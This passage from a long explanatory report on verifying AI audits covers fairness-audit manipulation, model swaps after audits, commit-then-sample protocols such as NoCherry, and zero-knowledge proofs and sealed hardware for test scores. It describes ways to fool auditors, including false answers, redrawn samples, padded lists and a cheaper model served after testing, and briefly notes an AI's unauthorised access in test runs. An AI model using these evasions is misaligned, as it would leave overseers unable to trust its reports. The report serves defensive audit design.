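Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to three real datasets. One describes 30,000 credit card clients, some of whom defaulted. COMPAS contains records of 6,172 people, which researchers use to predict reoffending. HateDay contains 81,000 Twitter posts, which a model must classify as hate speech or not. The team trained a model on part of each dataset, used another part as the candidate set, and had the auditor sample half of the candidates. In the calculation, the company wants to hide half of its gap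 and pass with 80% probability. The auditor in these rows has 50 canaries.

| Dataset and groups compared | Gap before cheating | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, hidden sample | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 20 | 79 | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Credit card clients, gender | 0.028 | 38 | 152 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
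| HateDay, language | 0.008 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the sample roughly doubles the chance of detection in most settings, but false answers on HateDay remain almost undetectable. The smaller language group makes up only 8% of the candidates and the original gap was tiny, so the company needs only 26 false answers among 36,450 to pass. With five canaries, the chance of detecting them is 0.28%. Godinot and colleagues recommend drawing the sample so that both groups are well represented. They also suggest making the company label the smaller group first, which might force it to make its remaining changes in the larger group, where each one has less effect.

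### Companies that are willing to gamble

These detection rates depend on how many answers the company decides to change. Godinot and colleagues' theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with a certain probability. Although they describe it as a lower bound on the effort of cheating, it doesn't show that a company needs to make that many changes.

The bank needs far fewer than 220 changes. The margin of 0.21 comes from a general inequality that holds for any approval rates, so it is very conservative. A tighter version in an appendix to the same paper lowers the number to 198. Based on the bank's approval rates and the usual bell-curve approximation, about 80 changes would give a 95% chance of passing. Five canaries would expose 80 changes about 15% of the time, which is much better than 2% but well short of 37%.

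A bank that accepts a lower than 95% chance of passing can make even fewer changes. Ten changes bring the gap in the candidate set down to exactly the limit of 0.25. The gap among the 400 sampled applications then has a roughly even chance of falling below the limit, which would let the bank pass. Ten changes in 2,000 is the same proportion as two in 400, so the chance of detection is again 2%.

Hiding the sample makes this bank fail about half the time, whereas two false answers guaranteed a pass in the ordinary audit. But the risk of exposure, which was supposed to deter the bank, hasn't changed. If the rules allow a second audit after a failure, the bank's overall chance of passing rises to about 75%, while its risk of exposure is still only about 3%. The improvement in detection therefore depends on the company being unwilling to gamble. Whether a company gambles depends partly on how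 the penalty for failing an audit compares with the penalty for a proven lie.

Even without cheating, the bank would pass a little over 40% of the time by luck, because a random sample of 400 applications can't reliably distinguish a gap of 0.26 from one of 0.25. The ten false answers raise its chance of passing by about ten percentage points. A bank that exceeded the limit by 0.10 would almost never pass by luck. It would need 100 false answers for an even chance, and five canaries would then expose it about 18% of the time.

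The same problem affects the results in the table. For the credit card clients compared by gender, the limit was 0.014 and the theorem's margin was about 0.047. No company can bring its gap to 0.047 below a limit of 0.014, because a gap can't be smaller than zero. In such cases, Godinot and colleagues assumed that the company would erase the gap entirely. They mention that this happened in some configurations, but by their formula it happened in all seven that they tested. Detection doubles because the company facing a hidden sample removes its whole gap, while the company facing an ordinary audit removes half. If the first company also removed only half, it would change the same proportion of answers as the second, and canaries would be no more likely to expose it.

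Even a cautious company knows the whole candidate set, so it can still give those applications special treatment that its customers don't get. Canaries can reveal this if their answers come from the public service. The results also hold only for people like those in the candidate set, so if the agreed applications are unusual, a pass reveals little about everyone else. Godinot and colleagues note that an auditor could avoid the candidate set by having the company run its model on encrypted questions, but with current methods this is slow and often requires changes to the model.

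The Meta case, Godinot and colleagues' motivating example, fits this scheme only in part. If regulators had drawn a hidden random sample from all the ads Meta ran in Japan, Meta couldn't have prepared for it by cleaning up the results of popular searches. But canaries would have caught nothing, because Meta really did delete the ads.

### Changing the model after the audit

A company can also answer every question truthfully, pass, and then replace the model. Researchers began to study this formally in 2022, when Yan and Zhang proposed a framework for "manipulation-proof" audits. The company tells the auditor what type of model it uses and answers honestly during the audit. Afterwards it may switch to any other model of that type that gives the same answers to the questions already asked, since the auditor could expose a different answer by asking again. The auditor tries to choose questions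 that leave the company as little room as possible to change the gap later.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, showed how little an auditor can achieve this way if the model is flexible enough. Take a model that can fit any pattern of answers whatsoever. Its answers to the audited questions say nothing about its answers to the rest, so the company can keep the audited answers and do as it likes elsewhere. The demographic parity gap can lie anywhere between −1 and +1 (the sign shows which group the model favours), a range of width 2. After the audit, the possible values of the gap still span a range of width

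2 − (*s*₁ + *s*₀),

where *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the shares of each group that the auditor asked about. If the auditor covers 10% of everyone in each group, the width only falls from 2 to 1.8.

Only the number of questions from each group appears in the formula, so it makes no difference which questions the auditor picks. Choosing each question based on earlier answers does no better than random sampling. In 2024 Godinot and colleagues extended this result to more realistic models, which can memorise any moderate number of answers and still perform well on everything else, as many modern models do.

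Godinot and colleagues also tested four types of model on three datasets, with audits that covered 10% of each dataset. The more easily a type of model could fit arbitrary answers, the more its gap could change after the audit. For some models built from decision trees, which are common in finance, the gap could still take almost any value on two of the datasets. For simple linear models, it could change very little on the two larger datasets. They hoped the results would persuade regulators to demand more than the ability to send questions and read answers.

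Ajarra and Basu (2026) argue in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that requiring a new model to repeat the old answers also burdens honest companies. Under Yan and Zhang's method, the auditor asks enough questions to more or less reconstruct the model, so a company that may not change any of those answers can hardly change its model at all. It may have good reasons to change it, such as a shift in the market or a larger set of customers. Comprehensive audits can take months, and few businesses can freeze their software for that long.

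Ajarra and Basu suggest auditing possible replacement models in advance. The company declares the family of models that it might switch to, and the auditor works out which of them have the same gap as the model it has just tested. The company may then switch to any of those, even if individual answers change. They prove that an auditor can identify these models in any finite family, but not in every infinite one. Their scheme assumes that the declaration is accurate, so the auditor would still need a way to find out whether the company later used a model from outside the family.

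A model can also change without any attempt to deceive, particularly if the audited company rents it from someone else. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested this with a venture capital task in which models read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's university varied, as did the founder's name, which signalled gender and origin. Facchini first tested four models in September 2025 and returned to them a year later. Two had been retired, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under exactly the same name.

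That model's pattern of bias had changed. In 2025 it offered founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more money than white American founders, and in 2026 that advantage was gone. The advantage for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. A test of all nine effects together found a clear difference between the two years (*p* = 0.005), but no single effect passed the strictest test. Facchini repeated the 2026 test five weeks later and detected no change, so random variation probably doesn't explain the difference between the years. The prompts were worded identically in both years. Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI altered the model or only how it ran the model, and the 2025 test did not record which version had answered.

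Replacement models differed from their predecessors too. DeepSeek's older model had given founders from elite universities more money, whereas its successor mainly funded them more often. Elite founders' advantage in the chance of getting funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, while their advantage in the amount received fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who relied on the old report would have looked for the bias in the amounts rather than in the chance of getting funded. Still, every model favoured elite founders in all 16 test runs that Facchini compared.

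A customer may get little warning of such changes. Providers promise anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before withdrawing a model, while New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year. In the two cases that Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral had promised six months' notice but gave three. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the switch in a changelog, but the responses did not reveal it.

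Facchini recommends that every response identify the version that produced it, and that a change of model trigger a new audit. This would help a customer notice when its audit is out of date, as long as the provider labels versions truthfully.

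## How can outsiders check that a sample was random?

An auditor who draws a sample knows how it was drawn, but when a company draws its own, outsiders have only its word that the draw was random. Suppose the developer with 10,000 transcripts publishes the 500 that it reviewed, and all of them are clean. Outsiders can read all 500 and still not know whether the developer picked them by hand, because a random draw is equally likely to produce any set of 500.

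The developer could also redraw until it gets a sample with no failures, even when failures are common. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transcripts contain a serious failure and that an automated filter has flagged them for the developer. A random sample of 100 misses all the failures about once in 68,000 draws. A laptop can make that many draws in seconds, and the developer can then publish the failure-free sample along with the unaltered program that produced it.

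### An unrecorded seed at the IRS

Random-number software starts from a seed, a number that determines everything the program then produces. Anyone who has the seed, the program and the list being sampled can repeat the draw and get the same sample. A case at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) shows why this check is useful but not enough.

The IRS audits some tax returns at random to estimate how well people comply with tax law. In July 2022 a news outlet reported that the selection for tax years 2017 and 2019 might not have been random, and the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) investigated. According to TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022), IRS researchers gave a contractor a seed before each filing season, and the contractor's software used it to generate 200 million random numbers between 0 and 1. Each return received one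 of the numbers as it came in, and the program selected the return if its number was no higher than a set rate for that kind of taxpayer. For 2017 the rates ran from 1 in 58,692 to 1 in 138.

A second contractor, which had not worked on either draw, reran the programs with the original seeds and selected the same tax returns in every week it compared. The rerun also uncovered a previously unnoticed bug. Since 2010 the program had been jumping back and reusing random numbers, so the IRS's sample was not quite the one it intended.

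But the IRS was short of auditors, and it later cut each year's sample from more than 10,900 returns to 4,000. Its researchers used new seeds for these cuts and didn't record them beforehand. TIGTA watched an official rerun the programs, and the seeds produced the same 4,000 returns. This confirmed which seeds the IRS had used, but not how many others someone might have tried first. If every return had the same chance of surviving the 2019 cut, an official who wanted to keep one particular taxpayer in the sample would have needed to try about three seeds on average, and seven or eight to keep two.

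TIGTA found no misconduct, but reported a risk that the choice of seeds had kept specific people in the sample. The researchers conceded that they could choose seeds "in a more public fashion", for instance in front of outsiders.

### Commit first, then draw

The IRS's main draw held up because the researchers had fixed the seed before any returns came in, but outsiders still have to trust the agency's records of when that happened. A procedure called commit-then-sample makes the order of events public. For the developer's transcripts, it works like this:

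1. The developer fixes the population by listing all 10,000 transcripts.
2. It publishes a cryptographic commitment, in this case a fingerprint of each transcript on the list.
3. Everyone waits for a random value that did not exist when the developer published the fingerprints, from a source that the parties named in advance and that none of them can influence.
4. A published rule turns that value into a sample. For instance, a computer can hash each fingerprint together with the random value, sort the results and take the first 500.
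5. The developer opens all 500 transcripts, and the auditor checks each one against its fingerprint.
6. The auditor counts any transcript that the developer can't or won't produce as a failure.

A developer that knew the random value before step 2 could adjust the list until the rule skipped its failures. A developer that could still edit transcripts after step 3 could rewrite the bad ones among the 500. Without the last step, it could claim that a broken disk had destroyed the files that showed failures. Sampling standards for financial audits likewise require auditors to count an item they can't examine as a failure.

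The random value must be public for the result to convince anyone besides the auditor. In the hidden-sample audit of a bank, the auditor picks the applications privately. This is enough to convince the auditor, but other people have to trust that the auditor didn't help the bank.

### Dice and ballots

Election officials have used a version of this procedure for years, and events in Ohio after the 2004 presidential election show what can happen without it. In a recount, Ohio law required each county to hand-count a random 3% of its ballots, according to Salon's *Mixed verdicts in Ohio recount-rigging case* (2007). If the hand count differed from the machine count, the county had to run a second random test, and if that also raised questions, it had to count every ballot by hand.

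According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio poll workers convicted*, prosecutors said that staff in Cuyahoga County spent three days behind closed doors picking ballots they knew would match, allegedly to avoid the work of a full hand count. People can therefore have a reason to rig a sample even if they aren't hiding a wrong result.

A jury convicted two of the workers in January 2007 and acquitted a third. The judge sentenced the two to 18 months in prison but suspended the sentence while they appealed, according to the court record in Election Law @ Moritz's *State v. Maiden* (2007). That November, with a new trial scheduled, they pleaded no contest and received probation without admitting wrongdoing, according to a news report reposted on Copswiki.

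Many US states now use risk-limiting audits, which limit the chance that a wrong result will survive. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended* (Rivest, 2018) credits them to the statistician Philip Stark. In one common version, auditors draw ballots at random and keep a running score that starts at 1. If the machines reported 60% of the vote for the winner and 40% for the loser, each ballot for the winner multiplies the score by 1.2 (60% divided by 50%), and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.8. The audit ends when the score reaches 20.

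If the reported winner had really tied or lost, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 would be at most 1 in 20. If the reported result was right, the audit checks about 150 ballots on average, or about 15,000 if the result was 51% to 49%. If the score never reaches 20, officials count every ballot by hand.

The audit doesn't work if someone can choose the ballots. In Colorado, staff roll a ten-sided die at least 20 times on the thirteenth day after an election while the public watches on a live stream (Colorado Secretary of State, 2020). The digits form a seed, which the state publishes. The seed for the November 2025 election was 54023377576816319259 (Colorado Secretary of State, *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election*, 2025). The software that selects ballots using the seed is open source. In Georgia, twenty participants each rolled one digit in May 2026 (Georgia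 Recorder, 2026).

The dice only help if officials have already finalized the ballot manifest, a list of how many ballots are in each box. In Orange County, California, a program by Rivest combines the seed with the manifest to produce the sample, according to the Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed*. Observers can reproduce the sample with other software.

Dice are slow, and some election officials have been wary of them. The computer scientist Arel Cordero reported in 2006 that these officials feared an association with gambling. He also found that concerns about public perception led to the rejection of technically better methods in favour of simpler ones.

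### The visa lottery

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea from ballots to computer systems whose data has to stay private. One of its examples was the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department awards 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspected that the government favoured certain people. The department couldn't easily prove them wrong, because its software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw, and publishing the list of applicants would have violated their privacy.

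Kroll and colleagues proposed that the department publish commitments to its source code and the applications, then obtain a random seed from a public ceremony or independent organisations. A cryptographic proof could show that the committed code, run on the committed applications, produced the announced winners.

Someone could also tamper with the random source. Dice can be loaded, and a person drawing balls from a machine can chill the ones they want beforehand and feel for the cold. An Iowa court convicted an employee of the Multi-State Lottery Association of installing software on the computer that drew the winning numbers and using what he learned to buy winning tickets. A source can be unfair even without tampering. The 1969 US draft lottery, for example, favoured some birth months over others.

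The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a public source of random values, but some people distrust it because the institute once approved a random-number method in which the National Security Agency had very likely hidden a back door. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommended mixing values from several sources. Proper mixing makes the result unpredictable as long as at least one contributor is honest.

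### Lead pipes

Regulators can also require a random sample without giving outsiders any way to check it. The US Environmental Protection Agency finalised a rule in 2024 that requires water utilities to verify their records of which pipes are not made of lead. According to the agency's fact sheet, EPA (2024), each utility must draw a random sample from the pipes on its non-lead list and inspect each sampled pipe at two points. A utility with 2,150 pipes on its list must check at least 341, and the minimum never exceeds 384. The utility can choose the pipes with a random number generator or a lottery method. It reports any lead pipes to the state, along with the version of the inventory it sampled from.

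*Don't look now* (Ricou and Epstein, 2026) points out that the rule includes no seed and doesn't require that anyone else be able to reproduce the draw. In earlier guidance on a similar task, the Oregon Health Authority told utilities to list their pipes in a spreadsheet and put a random number next to each. The usual spreadsheet function, RAND, generates new numbers whenever someone edits the sheet, so redrawing the sample takes one keystroke and leaves no record.

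Replacements are another weakness. If a utility can't get onto a property, it must randomly select another pipe. Ricou and Epstein call this "a free re-roll", because a utility that doesn't want to dig at an address can report that it couldn't get access.

Under one proposal, each utility would publish a fingerprint of its list of pipes. Once every utility had done so, the state would publish a single number from a source that neither side controls. A standard formula would combine that number with each pipe's identifier to reorder the list, and the first 341 pipes would be the sample. If the utility couldn't reach one of them, it would have to take the next pipe on the list. The utilities would still do all the digging, and the state's only new task would be to publish one number per cycle. Utilities on the standard schedule have until the end of 2034 to finish their checks, so there is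 time to add this.

### NoCherry

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, November 2026) presents NoCherry, a protocol that automates the procedure for digital data. Its main example is a private set of test questions for AI models, which outsiders can't inspect for mistakes. If Epoch AI had shown outside mathematicians ten randomly chosen FrontierMath problems, the chance that at least one was among the faulty 42% would have been over 99%, though the mathematicians would still have had to spot the error.

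With NoCherry, the owner adds 32 secret random bytes, called a salt, to the fingerprint of each item and hashes the result, so that outsiders can't test guesses about the items. The owner signs the list of hashes with a digital key and sends it to several registration servers run by independent organisations. Each server records when the list arrived. For items that the owner hasn't revealed, the servers see only the salted hashes.

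The random value comes from a randomness beacon, a public service that emits random values at set times. Nobody can predict or choose these values. NoCherry uses drand, which is run by a group called the League of Entropy and emits a value every three seconds. Its operators can produce a value only if enough of them cooperate. Each round has only one valid value, so they can't generate several and pick the one they like.

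The signed list names the beacon's current round, and the beacon's value two rounds later determines the sample. A server rejects the list unless it arrives more than a second before that value is due. This leaves the owner between two and five seconds to get the list to all the servers.

Naming the round ensures that all the servers use the same random value. Karamuk and colleagues sent lists to three servers with artificial delays between them. When each server used the next value after the list arrived, the servers disagreed in 7 of 60 trials with a spread of half a second and in all 60 with a spread of three seconds. Almost every disagreement produced two different samples from the same list, so a dishonest owner could have picked the better one. With a named round, all 807 accepted submissions used the correct round.

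Some honest submissions fail under this rule. When the owner's software relied on a public relay to find the current round, the servers accepted only 70% of immediate submissions, because the relay was often a few seconds behind. They accepted 97% when the software also checked its own clock.

The beacon's value and the list determine the sample, and each server signs a receipt. Anyone who has the receipts and the opened items can repeat every check offline, even if the servers have since shut down. If the owner does not open a selected item, the audit fails.

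The computation required is negligible. On a laptop, committing to 100,000 items took 0.2 seconds and checking a receipt took 0.1 to 0.25 seconds. The published list is about 67 bytes per item, or 6.7 megabytes for 100,000 items. Reading the opened items takes far more effort, and they are no longer secret once opened. If an owner opened a random 10% of a private test set in each of ten audits, outsiders would have seen about 65% of it after the tenth.

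A developer could cheat by writing its list after seeing the random value and persuading a server to record an earlier arrival time. The person relying on the audit therefore decides in advance which servers must sign, so the developer would need all of them to collude. Karamuk and colleagues sketch their security arguments but do not prove them in full. They ran their experiments on a single local set-up, and nobody has yet used the current version in production. They plan to use it first for a video benchmark run jointly by several institutions.

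### The chance of catching a bad item

Suppose *k* of the *n* items on the list are bad, and the draw selects *m* of them. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad item is

*P* = 1 − C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no bad item.

If ten of 1,000 items are bad, a random sample of 100 includes at least one of them with probability *P* = 0.65 and misses all ten with probability 0.35. The last column of this table shows what happens if the owner can secretly draw five samples and publish only the one most favorable to them.

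| Bad items among 1,000 | Chance that a sample of 100 catches at least one | Chance that all escape, one draw | Chance that all escape, best of five hidden draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.996 | 0.0045 | 0.022 |

How easily an auditor catches a given number of bad items depends on the share of the list the auditor reads. Ten bad items are as easy to catch among 10,000 as among 1,000 if the auditor reads 10% of the list, but that means reading 1,000 items instead of 100.

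Random samples are good at finding common problems but often miss rare ones. Anthropic found four incidents of unauthorised access among more than 141,000 test runs. A random 10% sample of those runs would have had about a two-in-three chance of missing all four. For failures that matter even if they happen once, a developer has to search everything, and outsiders need some way to check that search.

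In the last column of the table, the owner is caught only if all five draws are bad. This happens with probability *P*⁵, so the bad items go undetected with probability 1 − *P*⁵. For ten bad items, this is 1 − 0.65⁵, or 0.88. The penalty needed to deter cheating also rises steeply.

An owner who commits to a list can still choose a favorable sample by registering five versions of the list that differ only in their salts or in the order of the items. Each version gets its own sample, and the owner shows outsiders only the receipt for the cleanest one. Naming the beacon round doesn't prevent this, because all five versions can name the same round.

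NoCherry gives each list a name made up of the owner's key, a title and a sequence number. An honest server never registers two different lists under the same name. Suppose a customer tells the developer in advance that the October review must be registered as "transcripts, number 10" and signed by three particular servers. If at least one of the three is honest, only one list can collect all three signatures under that name.

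The developer could still register a list, see that the draw was bad, blame a faulty server and start again under a new name. To prevent this, the customer queries the servers directly after the draw to find out what they registered. If any of them holds a list that the developer signed under the agreed name, the audit uses that list, and the developer has to open the sample or fail. The rule is harsh on honest developers, because a real fault at one server also fails the audit.

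### Problems with the list and the reviewers

The easiest way to defeat these checks is still to leave the bad items off the list, and a developer can also omit some by accident, as Anthropic did. Karamuk and colleagues leave the completeness of the list to whoever runs the audit. Election officials check completeness with a separate compliance audit. Outsiders can also compare the list with records that someone kept for another purpose. Ricou and Epstein, for example, would count a state's pipes from billing records instead of the inventories that utilities file. A developer's billing records might work the same way. If it charged customers for 14,000 conversations in October but listed only 10,000, it would need to explain the difference.

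The developer could also commit to its transcripts every day, before anyone has reviewed them. It would then have to decide what to leave out before it knew which conversations would be embarrassing. An automatic filter could still remove some of the embarrassing ones immediately, so this makes cheating harder but not impossible.

A developer can hide bad items by padding a list as well as by leaving items out. Kroll and colleagues noted that the State Department could add invented applicants to the visa lottery. A developer could likewise add 9,000 trivial conversations to a list of 1,000 that includes ten bad ones. If the auditor still reads only 100 conversations, the chance of missing all ten rises from 35% to 90%. Sampling a fixed percentage avoids this, but the auditor must then read ten times as many conversations.

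The name rule also depends on knowing who owns which key. Anyone can create new keys for free, so a developer could register five lists under five keys that appear to belong to different organisations. The planned video benchmark avoids this by admitting only invited institutions and giving each a single identity. A customer would need to confirm, outside the protocol, which key belongs to the developer.

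Finally, reviewers have to recognise the bad items in a sample. If they notice only half of the serious failures they read, the chance that a 10% sample leads them to at least one of ten bad items falls from 65% to about 40%. Their method may also be unable to detect the problem. Some water pipes have a lead lining on the inside, but utilities check their pipes by looking at the outside. Ricou and Epstein point out that a utility could draw its 341 pipes at random, inspect every one as the rule requires, and find no lead linings however many there were.

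## Can a company prove a test result without revealing its model?

A developer that opens a transcript for an auditor reveals one conversation. To check a test score the same way, an outsider would have to rerun the test on the model, and many developers keep their models' weights secret.

Suppose a developer announces that its model scored 82% on a public test of 1,000 questions. Readers have to believe that the developer tested one particular set of weights, used the published questions, reported the model's actual answers, marked them correctly, and now gives customers the same model. Outsiders can get evidence for parts of this in three ways. The developer can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone did a computation correctly but reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. It can run the test in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can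 certify which code it ran. Or outsiders can query the service and compare its answers with those of the genuine model.

| Part of the claim | Zero-knowledge proof | Sealed hardware | Questioning the service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | Fingerprint fixes them | Fingerprint fixes them | No evidence |
| The test data | Usually public | Fingerprint fixes it, and the developer never sees it | Outsiders choose their own questions |
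| The computation | Mathematical proof | The chip's signature | No evidence |
| The scoring | Readers redo it, or a further proof covers it | Part of the certified program | No evidence |
| The model sold is the model tested | Proof of a customer's answer, on request | Signature on each answer | Statistical evidence |

### A proof for each answer

Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, distinguish proofs about how a company trained a model, about its score on a test, and about a single answer. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, combined proofs of single answers into a proof of a score. For the 1,000 questions, their method works like this:

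1. Software translates the model's calculations into a long list of equations. It produces one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
2. The developer runs the model on all the questions and stores the answers.
3. For each answer, the developer generates a proof that a model whose weights have a particular fingerprint gave that answer to that question.
4. The developer publishes the answers, the proofs and the checking key. Anyone can check the proofs, confirm that they all carry the same fingerprint, and mark the answers.
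5. Later, a customer who doubts an answer can demand a proof for it, which must carry the fingerprint from the test.

A developer that faked an answer would break at least one equation. Outsiders can't check the equations one by one, because they contain the secret weights and a small language model needs millions of equations. The proof system therefore encodes them as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 10 million can agree at no more than 10 million of the roughly 10⁷⁶ points the system can choose from, so a check at one random point would almost certainly expose tampering. The system also masks the values at that point so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

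If a developer publishes every answer, a competitor could train a copycat model on them. South and colleagues describe a further proof that checks all the others and reveals only the final score. But then readers can't calculate anything else from the answers. For example, they couldn't see that a face recognition system works much better on white men than on other people, which the full set of answers would show.

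The fifth step checks that customers are served by the model that earned the score. Proving every answer before sending it would be slow, so South and colleagues let the company answer immediately and prove the answer only if someone challenges it. Because the challenge comes after the answer, the company can't use the tested model only for the questions that will be challenged. If it secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of its answers, 30 random challenges would include at least one of those answers 96% of the time.

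A challenge exposes the company only if the cheaper model gave a different answer from the tested one, since otherwise the company can still prove the answer afterwards. If the two models agree on four out of five yes-or-no questions, the 30 challenges would expose the company about 45% of the time. The fingerprint covers only the weights, so a change to the standing instructions or filters would not be detected unless the company had agreed to include them in the computation.

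### Proof times

Making a proof takes much longer than running the model. South and colleagues took 3 seconds to prove one answer from an image classifier with 19,800 parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). For nanoGPT, a language model with 250,000 parameters, they needed 46 minutes and a 219-gigabyte proving key to prove a single token, which is a word or part of a word. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take more than three days on one machine, although several machines could share the work. Checking the single-token proof took under 3 seconds. They acknowledged that their system was too slow for frontier models.

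Proofs have since become much faster. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimates proof times for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Each of its proofs certifies how well a model predicts every next word in a given passage.

| Model | Parameters | Time to make one proof | What the proof covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small image classifier (South and colleagues) | 19,800 | 3 seconds | One image |
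| nanoGPT (South and colleagues) | 250,000 | 46 minutes | One token |
| Four language models (Liang and colleagues) | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds | 512 tokens |
| Largest language model (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 131 seconds | 512 tokens |

Liang and colleagues estimated the newer figures by timing each type of operation separately on a graphics processor (GPU), using made-up numbers of the right size, and adding up the results. They did not time a complete proof, and for some operations they interpolated between measured sizes. If the estimate is right, one GPU would take about a day and a half to prove a 13-billion-parameter model's results on 1,000 passages, plus roughly half an hour to commit to the weights. That would be practical for a developer making an important claim.

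Proving how a company trained its model takes far more computation. The company would need to prove every step in which the training software adjusted the weights. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took 882 seconds to prove each step for an image model with 10 million parameters, according to Liang and colleagues. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days.

Liang and colleagues' system certifies only the finished model's performance, although they call it a proof of training. It can't show, for instance, which data the developer used. It prevents the developer from tailoring the model to the test, because the developer has to commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the passages.

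### Sealed hardware

A developer can also run the test on a machine that neither it nor the auditor can tamper with, instead of proving the computation mathematically. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the program that runs and scores the test. The auditor then encrypts both and loads them into a sealed area of a processor, and the developer loads its encrypted weights into the same area. Neither side can see what the other has loaded.

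The processor decrypts everything inside the sealed area, runs the test and produces one score. It then signs a certificate containing the score and the fingerprints of the weights, the questions, the testing program and the software the sealed area started with. The certificate goes into a public log. When the developer later serves customers from a sealed area, the software there checks that the weights match the fingerprint in the log, and each answer comes with a signature that links it to the tested model and its score.

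Sealed hardware would not have kept the FrontierMath problems from OpenAI, which owned most of them. But certificates of this kind could have shown customers in April 2025 that the o3 they were buying was not the system that produced the December score.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype using Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's cloud version of the technology. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, with 500 prompts from each of three standard tests covering general knowledge, summarising, and toxic or manipulative requests. The sealed area had too little memory for the full model, so they compressed it by storing each weight in four bits. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU with room for longer prompts.

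That difference is a problem for part of the design. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the developer compress models that don't fit inside a sealed area, which certifies that the small version came from the large one. The developer then tests the small version and sells the large one. But the certificate doesn't show that the two versions behave alike, and they behaved differently on this test.

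The prototype was also slow. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU, so a 500-word answer would take about six minutes. Schnabl and colleagues put its cost at 21.7 times that of the GPU, but their own prices, $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the sealed area and $0.12 on the GPU, give a ratio of about 48. The lower figure matches the cost of an ordinary processor without a sealed area.

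Most of this overhead comes from running the model without a GPU. Some newer GPUs have their own sealed mode. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that sealing one of these, Nvidia's H100, reduced a similar Llama model's output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request. Schnabl and colleagues noted that the sealed mode did not extend across several GPUs, which the largest models need.

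Everyone who relies on such a certificate has to trust the maker of the hardware. The prototype runs on hardware from Amazon, which also develops AI models, so relying on a certificate for one of Amazon's own models would require trusting Amazon. The hardware can also have flaws, and researchers have repeatedly broken into sealed areas, for example with the Foreshadow and Plundervolt attacks on Intel's SGX. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that readers can rely on whichever one they trust. But this puts the weights and the questions on more machines, and a break-in at any one of them would leak both.

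### An examiner picks the loan applications

*ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a bank to show an examiner how differently its model treats two groups of applicants, without handing over the model or the customers' records. The design is named after SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve's guidance on the models that banks use. Uddin and colleagues accept that sealed hardware is faster and simpler, but they prefer mathematical proofs for bank supervision because proofs don't depend on a hardware maker.

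They tried it on real US mortgage applications from 2022. The model was a simple formula that used an applicant's income, the size of the loan, the applicant's debts relative to income, and the loan relative to the value of the home. After training it, they had 102,477 other applications on which to measure the gap between the approval rates of white and non-white applicants. The attestation worked as follows:

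1. The examiner issues a random value after the bank has fixed its data. A published rule uses the value to pick 32,768 applications, with the same share of non-white applicants as in the full set.
2. The bank divides these into 32 batches of 1,024 and generates a proof for each. Each proof reveals only the totals for the two groups that the examiner needs to work out their approval rates.
3. The examiner checks the 32 proofs, adds up the totals and calculates the gap.

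Each proof took about 4 seconds to make, and the examiner's software could check all 32 in under 2 seconds. The gap was 0.0624, compared with 0.0653 for all 102,477 applications. Uddin and colleagues used 0.05 as an illustrative limit, so this model would have failed.

The large sample was necessary. In their simulations, the examiner flagged a model with a true gap of 0.07 only 13% of the time with a sample of 1,024 applications, and 89% of the time with 32,768. But when they put thousands of applications into a single proof, the running totals outgrew the range of numbers the software could handle. With 8,192 real applications, the result was off by 98%. An examiner would therefore have to check the design of the computation as well as the proofs.

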